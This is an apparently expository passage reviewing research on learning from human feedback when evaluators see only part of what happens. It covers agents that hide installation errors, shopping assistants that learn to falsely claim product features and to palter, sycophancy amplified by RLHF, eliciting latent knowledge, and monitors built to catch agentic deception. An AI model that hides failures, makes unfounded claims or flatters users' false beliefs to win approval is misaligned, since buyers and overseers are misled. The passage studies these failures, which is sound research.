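| **NumPy, 50% success, 10% trust in quiet success** | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Standard training failed in all four settings, and belief-aware training found the best policy in three. Lang and colleagues attribute the remaining failure to the ambiguity in the CUDA example. The second CUDA setting has the same ambiguity, so the theory did not guarantee success there either, and they attribute their method's success in that setting to luck.

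The two results may have a less accidental explanation. When several sets of rewards fit the feedback, the set that training reaches depends on where it starts and how the algorithm updates the rewards. Suppose a learner settles on the fitting rewards with the smallest sum of squares, and the evaluator thinks the two kinds of CUDA success are equally likely. In the first setting, the learner would assign a reward of about −3.1 to a hidden failure and −4 to a visible one, so it would hide errors. In the second, it would assign about 2 to stopping and −2.5 to an attempt with normal logging, so it would stop. This matches both results, though the actual training may not have settled on the smallest rewards.

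Knowing the evaluator's beliefs can make the outcome worse, as an example from Lang and colleagues shows. Actions a and b look identical to the evaluator and are each worth, say, 1 point, while c looks different and is worth 2. Standard training correctly chooses c. But if the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, values of 11 for a and −9 for b also fit the feedback, because they average 1. A learner that took the evaluator's beliefs into account and arrived at those values would choose a.

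The correction also leaves the evaluator as mistaken as before. In the second CUDA setting, stopping is worth 1 point, but the evaluator still thinks it is worth −4.4. A developer who compared the two trained policies by the evaluator's approval would prefer the worse one.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

Nobody will know an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so it matters how errors in B carry over to the inferred returns. Theorem 5.4 covers cases without ambiguity. If the assumed matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

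size of the error in G̃ ≤ ρ · (size of G) · Q

where Q depends only on B. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's value, so a nearly correct B leads to a nearly optimal policy.

Q can be large, however. In the NumPy example, if stopping after Python is worth zero, a quiet success is worth 5. An evaluator who gives a quiet success a 90% chance values the ambiguous log at 4.5. A developer who assumed 92% would infer that a success is worth 4.5 / 0.92, or 4.9. If the true figure is 10% and the developer assumes 12%, the inferred value is 0.5 / 0.12, or 4.2. The same mistake of two percentage points produces an error nearly eight times as large, because feedback from an evaluator who hardly considers an explanation contains little information about its value.

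The theorem does not help when some ambiguity remains or when the assumed beliefs are badly wrong. Specifying the matrix for a real evaluator is also far from feasible, because it would need a row for every log an agent might produce and a column for everything the agent might have done, and it would differ from person to person. A developer could instead assume that evaluators reason perfectly, but would then have to specify what the evaluators expect of the agent before they see any log.

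Inferring evaluators' beliefs from their choices requires further assumptions. An evaluator who approves of a log with no error messages may think nothing went wrong, or may suspect a hidden failure and not mind much. Lang and colleagues suggest starting instead from evaluators' expectations about the few features those evaluators care about.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Patrick Forré took up that suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which drops the assumption that evaluators hold probabilities over whole sequences of states. Their evaluator judges how strongly an attempt shows each of a set of features, such as a program's validity, simplicity or vulnerability to attack. The attempt's value is the sum of its feature strengths, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature.

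An evaluator might miss a security flaw in a program. If they never recognise such a flaw in any program, their feedback contains no information about how much they dislike these flaws, and is consistent with a reward that favours them. If they do notice the flaw in another program that otherwise looks the same, the difference between the two ratings is the value they place on the flaw. A developer who knows that the evaluator missed the flaw in the first program can then correct that rating.

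In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible attempt are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators have believed they saw. This condition is much easier to satisfy than a requirement that evaluators' beliefs be correct, since a mistaken belief about one program can still be informative if the developer knows about it. Knowing about it is difficult, though, and a developer who could list the flaws that evaluators had missed could have told the evaluators about them.

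Lang and Forré therefore also prove that a developer can use a broader model of the evaluator instead of an exact one, if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The first requirement makes the second harder to meet, because a broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. In an example with a simulated hand and a button, a model that allows different rewards for mirror images of the same scene is too broad, but it becomes usable if the developer assumes that the evaluator ignores orientation.

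For practical use, they propose taking the features from a large pretrained model's internal representations, in the hope that human concepts are simple combinations of those features. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper contains no experiments with people. Its main results also assume that evaluators can assign a numerical value to what they see, though an appendix covers comparisons.

### An assistant that shares the human's goal

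So far, the human has only rated what the agent did, and the agent has seen everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) relaxes both assumptions. In its games, a human and an assistant each see part of the situation, both act, and both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is.

Rewarding an assistant for what happens after its work, rather than for how the work looked, can reverse the incentive to hide errors. For example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is switched off. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns them both 1 point if CUDA works and loses them both 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would average −0.5 points, so the human doesn't run it and both get 0. If the assistant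 switches logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful install, and the average rises to 0.5, so the best assistant switches logging on even though the log reveals its failures.

Even so, an assistant with the right goal may withhold information. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with the other software. If it can't tell the human any other way, its best option is to leave the incompatible versions off the list. A human who knows that it does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of human and assistant strategies in which the assistant withholds nothing, if withholding is judged by what a human who knows the assistant's whole policy can learn.

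That result assumes a human who plays perfectly. A human who makes more mistakes when the options are close in value can do slightly better with less information. In another example, a command has two possible flags. The wrong flag is worth 0 points, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page shows which flag is right and what it is worth, while a summary shows only which is right. The simulated human earns about 3.93 points on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because with the summary they never face a close choice between 1 and 0.

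These results show that missing information is a poor test of whether an agent is deceptive. They don't provide a way to train the agent, because they concern an assistant that already pursues the human's true reward, which is what preference training was supposed to produce.

### Doing without a belief matrix

Work from 2026 mostly avoids specifying evaluators' beliefs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-written belief states don't transfer to open-ended tasks, and adds a second model that monitors the agent by reading its full record. The monitor writes a critique, which a fixed verifier scores as c if it accuses the agent of deception and the record supports the accusation, 0 if it correctly reports no deception, and −c otherwise. The agent receives its usual reward minus a multiple of the monitor's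 score.

With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium of this game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. This still holds if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average score for any critique is off by less than c/2. The correct scores for a right critique and a wrong one differ by at least c, so errors that small can't reverse their order. The penalty must still outweigh what the agent gains by misleading the evaluator.

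Li and colleagues tested their method on models with four and eight billion parameters. They report that agents succeeded without deception on a simulated shopping task 39.8% more often than with the strongest alternative, and that the gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. The method requires a complete record instead of knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs. A monitor could catch an agent that suppressed error messages if the record included the agent's commands, but it can't report effects that nobody recorded.

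A simpler correction uses only the evaluator's false positive rate and the share of successes it wrongly rejects. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of successes and 30% of failures. If it approves 60% of a policy's attempts, the true success rate is 50%. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) corrects an automatic evaluator's rewards using rates measured on a separate set of tasks. It assumes that these rates stay roughly fixed, but preference training can change them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the policy after training, so a developer who had measured the false positive rate beforehand would have counted much of the policy's added persuasiveness as real success.

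*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) relaxes the need for exact beliefs, but in a different problem, where the learning system sees only part of the situation. It bounds the error in the learned reward when the system can only estimate hidden facts, such as what a user believes or wants. It doesn't address evaluators who misjudge what an agent did.

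### Asking the model what it knows

An evaluator who can't see whether an installation failed might ask the agent. If the agent answered honestly, the evaluator could judge the attempt almost as if they had seen all of it, and nobody would need to model the evaluator's beliefs. Researchers call the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it as designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system that honestly reports its beliefs, including those about things its developers can't observe.

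Rewarding correct answers to questions that developers can check may not make a model honest on the rest, because two different kinds of system would earn full marks. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes them using terms from a 2021 report by Christiano and others. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they have. If an installation fails and the failure appears in the log, both systems report it. If the failure is hidden, the translator still reports it, but the simulator says that all went well.

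Friedl and colleagues prove that no strategy whose feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. As in Lang and colleagues' theorem, the feedback fits more than one answer, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't help. Better evaluators would reduce the problem, but there will still be facts they can't check. A person may even have all the data and be unable to interpret it, as with the raw distance measurements from a drone's laser sensor.

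The theorem rules out certainty that the agent is honest, but it does not establish how likely an honest agent is. Training might still favour honesty, for instance if translating turned out to be simpler than simulating a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims to encourage honesty by training a model on judgements labelled by quality and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate, and it could end up answering as if for a more careful human instead.

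The theorem also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers found directions in those activations that track whether a statement is true, without using any labels. But Wen and colleagues' probe did no better than guessing on their programs. Lang and colleagues also point out that a developer would still have to translate the model's concepts into human ones.

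## Shopping advice rated before and after the outcome is known

An agent that installs software can hide a failure because the evaluator sees only its log. Similarly, a shopping assistant can falsely tell a buyer that a television has 8K resolution, and the buyer won't find out until it arrives. If the buyer rates the advice right after the conversation, the rating depends on what the assistant led them to expect.

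In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop to see what an assistant learns from ratings given before the outcome is known. They then had the evaluator rate the advice after finding out how the purchase went. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) because a model supplies the outcome, so nobody has to buy anything.

### The simulated shop

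Each scenario offers three products of one type, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners, each with a price and eight features. The assistant has the full table of features, though some entries read "not specified". The buyer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, but sees at most the prices and has to ask the assistant whether a product meets it.

The researchers score each purchase by its true utility:

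- 0 if the buyer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- 1 if the product has the feature and the buyer doesn't mind the price
- the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature and the buyer wants the lowest price

If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, a price-conscious buyer who picks the dearer one gets 0.77.

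All the feedback used in training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model playing the buyer, rather than from people. The model compared the service of two stores' assistants and chose the more satisfactory one. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. They trained two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as the assistants, using both PPO and DPO.

The simulated buyer also rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Its instructions reserved a 5 for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", although it couldn't check accuracy. A high rating for a false claim is therefore a misjudgment, and can't be explained by a preference for cheerful sales talk.

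To check the stand-in, the researchers had people compare two stores in ten of the training scenarios, with 30 people per scenario. The model's choice matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

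### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe the immediate rating as a measure of foresight value, the utility that the buyer expects after the conversation. Hindsight value replaces the buyer's beliefs about the product with a simulator's:

foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the buyer's beliefs

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

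Here s is the state of the world, including the product's real features, z is the buyer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) is the average utility that results. Both formulas include z because the buyer's state of mind still determines what they buy, but in the second formula it no longer affects what the product turns out to be like.

Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution and the buyer doesn't mind the price. If the assistant falsely claims that the television has 8K, the buyer is 90% sure that it does and buys it, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the assistant admits that the feature is missing, the buyer buys nothing and the value is 0. The false claim therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the honest answer, and the gap grows if the assistant can make the buyer 99% sure. When the rating is based on the true outcome, the false claim scores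 −1 and the honest answer scores 0.

The simulator can make mistakes and still reward honesty. If it gets the feature wrong 20% of the time, regardless of what the assistant said, the false claim earns an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6, which is still below 0. Recommending a television that has 8K earns an average of 0.6. The errors move both values closer to zero but don't change their order. Making the buyer more confident doesn't raise the reward, because it doesn't make the simulated television more likely to have the feature.

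This argument requires the simulator's errors to be independent of what the assistant says. If the simulator read the conversation, a confident claim about 8K might lead it to simulate a satisfied customer, and the original incentive would return. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. They argue that, with the conversation left out, even the assistant's own model can serve as the simulator.

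Independence doesn't protect against a simulator that is wrong more often than right about some product. If the simulator gave the television without 8K a 70% chance of having 8K, recommending that television would earn 0.4, and the assistant would learn to recommend it. The assistant would be repeating the simulator's mistake, even though it couldn't have caused it. Evaluators also still consider the conversation when rating, so a pleasant manner can raise their ratings even when the outcome is fixed.

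How long evaluators should wait depends on the decision. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is 18 for N = 0, about 2.2 for N = 20 and 0.09 for N = 50. A shopper discovers a missing feature soon after delivery, but the effects of bad investment advice may take years to appear. Simulating the outcome would therefore save more waiting for investment advice, but it would also be much harder. The proof assumes that evaluators observe the real outcome, so it doesn't cover errors in the simulation.

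### Ratings and utility in the simulation

Training on immediate feedback raised the simulated buyers' satisfaction and lowered their true utility. In the Llama-2-7B run with PPO, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and utility at −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the buyers must have bought a product that didn't meet their requirement. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction stayed high and utility rose to 0.18.

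In one scenario, a buyer wanted an 8K television, but all three on offer were 4K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them were 8K, and the buyer chose the cheaper of the two. After hindsight training, the assistant explained that none of the three met the requirement, and the buyer left without a television.

PPO with immediate feedback did more damage than DPO. Unlike DPO, PPO has the model write new answers during training, which may have given it more chances to find claims that buyers liked. The July 2026 version of the paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues also covers restaurant recommendations and online course advice, where immediate feedback again raised satisfaction while utility fell.

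Most of the hindsight results use partial hindsight, where the buyer gets only limited information about the outcome, so some errors can go undetected. In one scenario, a buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant said that only the $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too. The buyer took the $950 model, for a utility of 0.81. Learning that its racks were adjustable would not have exposed the mistake. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which reveals everything, but real customers seldom learn that much about products they didn't buy.

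### Two hundred people in the shop

For the later test, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through the survey site Prolific. Each took part in one of ten scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with DPO on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. The researchers gave each person a shopping requirement. Participants could ask about the feature or the price, read replies the assistant had written in advance, and then buy a product or leave.

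Participants rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate is based on the returns.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before the outcome (1–5)** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
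| **Rating after the outcome (1–5)** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret rate** | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row could not have told the two assistants apart. The difference of 0.05 is about a third of its standard error, so it is not evidence that people preferred the assistant trained on immediate feedback. Once people knew the outcome, that assistant's average rating fell by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed.

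People who initially rated the hindsight-trained assistant highly tended to have made better purchases. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, the researchers found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility.

This is good evidence that people make better choices with the hindsight-trained assistant. But the test did not include the model from before training, so the only evidence that immediate feedback raised approval comes from the simulated buyers. Participants also spent imaginary money on products they had not chosen to look for. They read replies written in advance for only ten scenarios, so the 200 responses carry less information than 200 separate conversations would.

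### Effects outside the shop

The researchers also tested the models trained on shopping advice on unrelated benchmarks, without further training. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that language models tend to answer falsely. In the version they used, each question has one true and one false option, and a model scores a point if it assigns the true one a higher probability. Models trained on immediate feedback scored lower than the starting models, while those trained on hindsight feedback scored higher.

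The pattern was similar on HaluEval, which tests for made-up information, and on TrustLLM, a collection of tests from which the researchers took measures of hallucination, sycophancy and privacy. Hindsight training gave better results than immediate feedback, which left models worse than before training. An assistant that learns to exaggerate about televisions may therefore become less reliable on other subjects. However, the benchmarks measure short answers to set questions, so they don't establish how either model would advise someone about a medicine, for example.

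### How often the assistant claimed a feature

In *Machine Bullshit* (July 2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues looked more closely at what the models trained on immediate feedback had learned. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, such a speaker can ignore it.

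The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shop scenarios and made three versions of its entry in the assistant's table. The required feature was present in one, absent in another and unspecified in the third. A language model then classified what the assistant told the buyer about the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed present, before training | Claimed present, after training |
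|---|---|---|
| **Present** | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| **Unspecified** | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| **Absent** | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Unlike the false positive rate, which concerns evaluators' verdicts, these rates measure the assistant's claims. A claim in the second row may be true, but the assistant has no grounds for it. Llama-2-7B's rates rose similarly, from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

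Because the three versions are equally common, the results also show how reliable the assistant is when it says a product has the feature. Before training, the assistant's table supported 73% of these claims (87.5 out of 120.2). After training, it supported 39%, compared with 33% for an assistant that always made the claim. Claims that the feature was absent were about as reliable after training (79%) as before (75%), but the assistant made far fewer of them.

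The trained assistant still claimed absent features less often than unspecified ones, so "indifference" is a slight exaggeration. Cramér's V, which measures the overall association between the table and the claims from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

### The Bullshit Index

A false claim might come from a model that has the facts wrong or from one whose claims no longer follow its own estimates. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues asked the model, apart from the conversation with the buyer, whether the product had the feature. They read off the probability it gave to answering yes, and used this as its internal estimate p. The claim y is 1 if the assistant told the buyer that the feature was present and 0 if it told them it was absent. The index measures how loosely the two are connected:

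Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

r = (mean p when y = 1 − mean p when y = 0) / σ · √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between estimates and claims, σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and q is the share of claims that the feature is present. An index of 0 means the claims follow the estimates perfectly, and an index of 1 means the two have no linear relationship.

Take four invented products and three assistants with the same internal estimates:

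| | Internal estimate | Sincere assistant | Careless assistant | Lying assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product A** | 90% | Present | Present | Absent |
| **Product B** | 70% | Present | Present | Absent |
| **Product C** | 30% | Absent | Absent | Present |
| **Product D** | 10% | Absent | Present | Present |
| **Correlation** | | 0.95 | 0.37 | −0.95 |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

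The careless assistant claims the feature for products with an average estimate of 0.567 and denies it for one with an estimate of 0.3. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.316 and q is 0.75, so r is 0.267 / 0.316 × 0.433, or 0.37. The liar's claims follow its estimates as closely as the sincere assistant's do, but in reverse, so the two get the same index and differ only in the sign of r.

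In the shopping setting, the index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it. The correlation between the internal estimates and the claims therefore fell in size from about 0.62 to 0.34. The estimates accounted for about 39% of the variation in claims before training and 11% afterwards.

If an assistant claims that every product has every feature, its claims don't vary, so the correlation behind the index is undefined. The index also doesn't measure how optimistic the claims are. An assistant that claimed a feature whenever it estimated the probability at above 20% would mislead many buyers, yet could still get a fairly low index. The rates of false claims are easier to interpret than the index.

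### Whether the model still had the facts

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. Their main evidence comes from comparing the models' claims with their internal estimates. After training, both Llama models claimed features much more often, and the increase was largest where their own estimates were low. If training had made the models believe that every product was excellent, low estimates would have become rare, and the claims would still have matched the estimates.

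This supports the conclusion that claims changed more than estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates stayed accurate, because the paper doesn't report how often they were right before and after training. The question also allowed only yes or no, so it is unclear what a good estimate would be for an unspecified feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a one-word answer may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

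The TruthfulQA result makes it harder to claim that training changed only what the model reports. Scores on that benchmark, which also depend on the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, fell after training on immediate feedback. Training may therefore have changed some of the model's answers to factual questions even when there was no buyer to please. The two findings are still compatible, since reading a feature from a table in the prompt is easier than recalling a fact.

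Neither result shows that the assistant intended to mislead anyone. As with deceptive inflation, training could make false claims more common simply because buyers liked them.

### Misleading advice without a false statement

Some of the trained assistant's advice was misleading even though its individual statements were defensible. One buyer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. The assistant correctly recommended a $302 model before training, but afterward it recommended a $268 model, saying it "may meet your requirement". The table didn't specify that model's filter, and the assistant didn't mention that the $302 model definitely had a HEPA filter.

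Liang and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. They used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to check for paltering, unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and empty rhetoric. All four became more common in the shopping advice after training. Paltering rose by 57.8%, apparently in percentage points, and unverified claims by 55.6%. On two other sets of questions, one about advice in many fields and one about politics, the increases were mostly below 10%.

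The researchers also estimated how much lower utility was when an answer contained each fault, holding the other three constant. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. For unverified claims, the drop was between 0.5 and 0.6 both times. These figures may overstate the harm caused by paltering itself, because an assistant probably palters more when no good product is available, and the buyer can't do well in that case anyway.

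The labels are also uncertain. In a check with 1,200 people, ten people judged each combination of answer and fault, and they barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The AI judge matched the majority judgment in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

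When Liang and colleagues showed another 300 people the AI judge's reasoning, those people agreed with it about 90% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them. A precise figure for the increase in weasel words means little if people can hardly agree on what counts as weasel words. It is much easier to judge whether an assistant claimed that a television had 8K resolution, so the false-claim results deserve more confidence.

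### A task that rewards optimism

Optimistic advice is almost guaranteed to please buyers in the experiment's shop because they can't check a specification, read a review or come back to complain before giving the immediate rating. *Machine Bullshit* also focuses on the cheapest product because buyers most hope for a cheap product with the right feature. The theory already predicts that successful training will favour false claims under these conditions, and the experiment shows that ordinary training methods do so with 10,000 comparisons. It doesn't measure how often this happens in shops where customers can look things up.

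The remedy would also often be harder to apply than this design suggests. The product table shows whether a purchase meets the requirement, so a developer could get much of the benefit by showing the evaluator the table before the rating. Hindsight would be more useful for consequences that no table lists, such as whether a course leads to a job. But a simulator would be less reliable at predicting these, and its errors might favour some kinds of advice over others.

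The trained models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but greater ability would not remove the incentive. The assistant already had the facts it needed, and a more capable one could use them to mislead the buyer more skilfully. Stronger models usually get more honesty training, which might counteract the pressure from ratings. Neither of Liang and colleagues' papers tests this, because the larger commercial models in *Machine Bullshit* were not trained further on the shopping task.

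For two of those models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the paper reports a Bullshit Index of 0.952 and 0.987 on the questions about advice in many fields. Even an honest assistant could get an index near 1 on this test, because it used only cases where the prompt stated a fault in the product, and measured whether the assistant disclosed it. If a model is nearly certain of every fault, its estimates hardly vary, and the correlation can be close to zero even if it discloses almost all of them. The correlations printed beside the index are also about ten times too large to produce it, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

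## Agreement with users' false beliefs as optimisation increases

Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant told buyers what they hoped was true. Many users also tell an assistant what they already believe, and a model trained for approval can just agree. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it endorses a user's stated or implied belief even when that belief is false. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy. Sycophancy also illustrates how a modest bias in people's comparisons can become a much larger bias in a model's behaviour.

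### A small preference for agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all five tended to adapt their answers to the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even when the user added "but I'm really not sure". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users questioned its answers.

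To test whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each comparison differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression predicted the person's choice from those labels. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness helped too. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6%.

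Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that agreed with them to bare corrections and to corrections that explained the mistake. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Human evaluators also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came more from persuasive writing than from a liking for being agreed with.

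Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the language model adopted users' wrong answers and repeated their mistakes less often. But Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes more often during its reinforcement learning, which also involved this reward model.

### When optimisation amplifies a behaviour

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a condition that separates the two outcomes. It follows from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score r by exp(b · r) / Z. Here b is the optimisation strength, the inverse of the KL coefficient β, and Z is the average of exp(b · r) under the starting policy.

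Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The average of A under the starting policy is the share of agreeing answers before training. After training, the share is the average of A · exp(b · r), divided by Z. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in share = (average of A · exp(b · r) − average of A × average of exp(b · r)) / Z

The expression in brackets is the covariance of A and exp(b · r) under the starting policy:

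change in share = Cov(A, exp(b · r)) / Z

Z is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The derivation doesn't depend on what A measures, so the same condition applies to flattery or to long answers.

Suppose 30% of the starting policy's answers agree with the user. Agreeing answers score 1.0 and correcting answers 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 · b):

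| Optimisation strength b | Agreeing share, starting from 30% | Agreeing share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 41% | 1.6% |
| **2** | 54% | 2.7% |
| **4** | 76% | 6.9% |
| **10** | 98% | 60% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that evaluators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At strength 4, a bias of that size raises the policy's agreement rate from 30% to 76%. If evaluators chose the agreeing answer only 56% of the time, in line with the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, the rate would still rise to 53% at strength 4 and 83% at strength 10.

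The last column gives the results for a starting policy that is confident of the facts. For a two-way split like this one, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average weights, where p is the starting share of agreement. If p is close to zero, training has few agreeing answers to promote. The odds of agreement still grow by the same factor, though, and at strength 10 the confident policy agrees 60% of the time. Shapira and colleagues' claim that confidence "effectively eliminates" amplification therefore holds only for weak optimisation.

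Because the weighting is exponential, strong optimisation gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, while weak optimisation favours the group with the higher average score. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are excellent, score 5. Corrections have the lower average, 0.5, so at strength 0.1 agreement rises only from 30% to 31%. At strength 1 the excellent corrections get most of the weight, and agreement falls to 7%. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally appealing.

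### How comparisons create the gap

A reward model can learn to favour agreement in general only from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that evaluators choose the agreeing answer into log odds, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the evaluators' choices, this average equals the gap between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers. Otherwise, the average must exceed an error term to guarantee that agreeing answers have the higher mean score.

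Evaluators can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average log odds favour correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons. But a 60% chance of winning equals log odds of 0.41, and a 1% chance equals −4.6, so the average is −0.09, slightly in favour of correction.

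This example should not reassure developers much, though, because the negative average guarantees less agreement only under very weak optimisation. At strength 1, training has nearly eliminated the absurd answers and made the plausible ones more common, and agreement rises from 30% to 37%. Agreement also rises in Shapira and colleagues' general counterexample if the optimisation is strong enough.

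Evaluators may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are important, the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

Newer measurements suggest that the bias is weaker and less uniform than the 2023 results implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people compared responses: Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response,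 minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All comparisons** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| **Valid factual claims** | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| **Invalid moral or interpersonal claims** | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement therefore comes from cases where the user was right. The last row matters more for sycophancy, and the datasets give conflicting results there. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture about shared mistakes, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, their users and the models that wrote the responses.

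A preference for agreement with valid claims may still do harm. The theory treats the reward for each prompt separately, whereas a real reward model must generalise across prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the reward model could learn from valid claims that agreement earns approval, then apply the same rule to false ones.

### Measured gaps and best-of-N selection

Shapira and colleagues compared the scores that three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, gave to agreeing and accurate answers. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user scored higher on average. The proportion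 was similar for all three reward models, including the largest.

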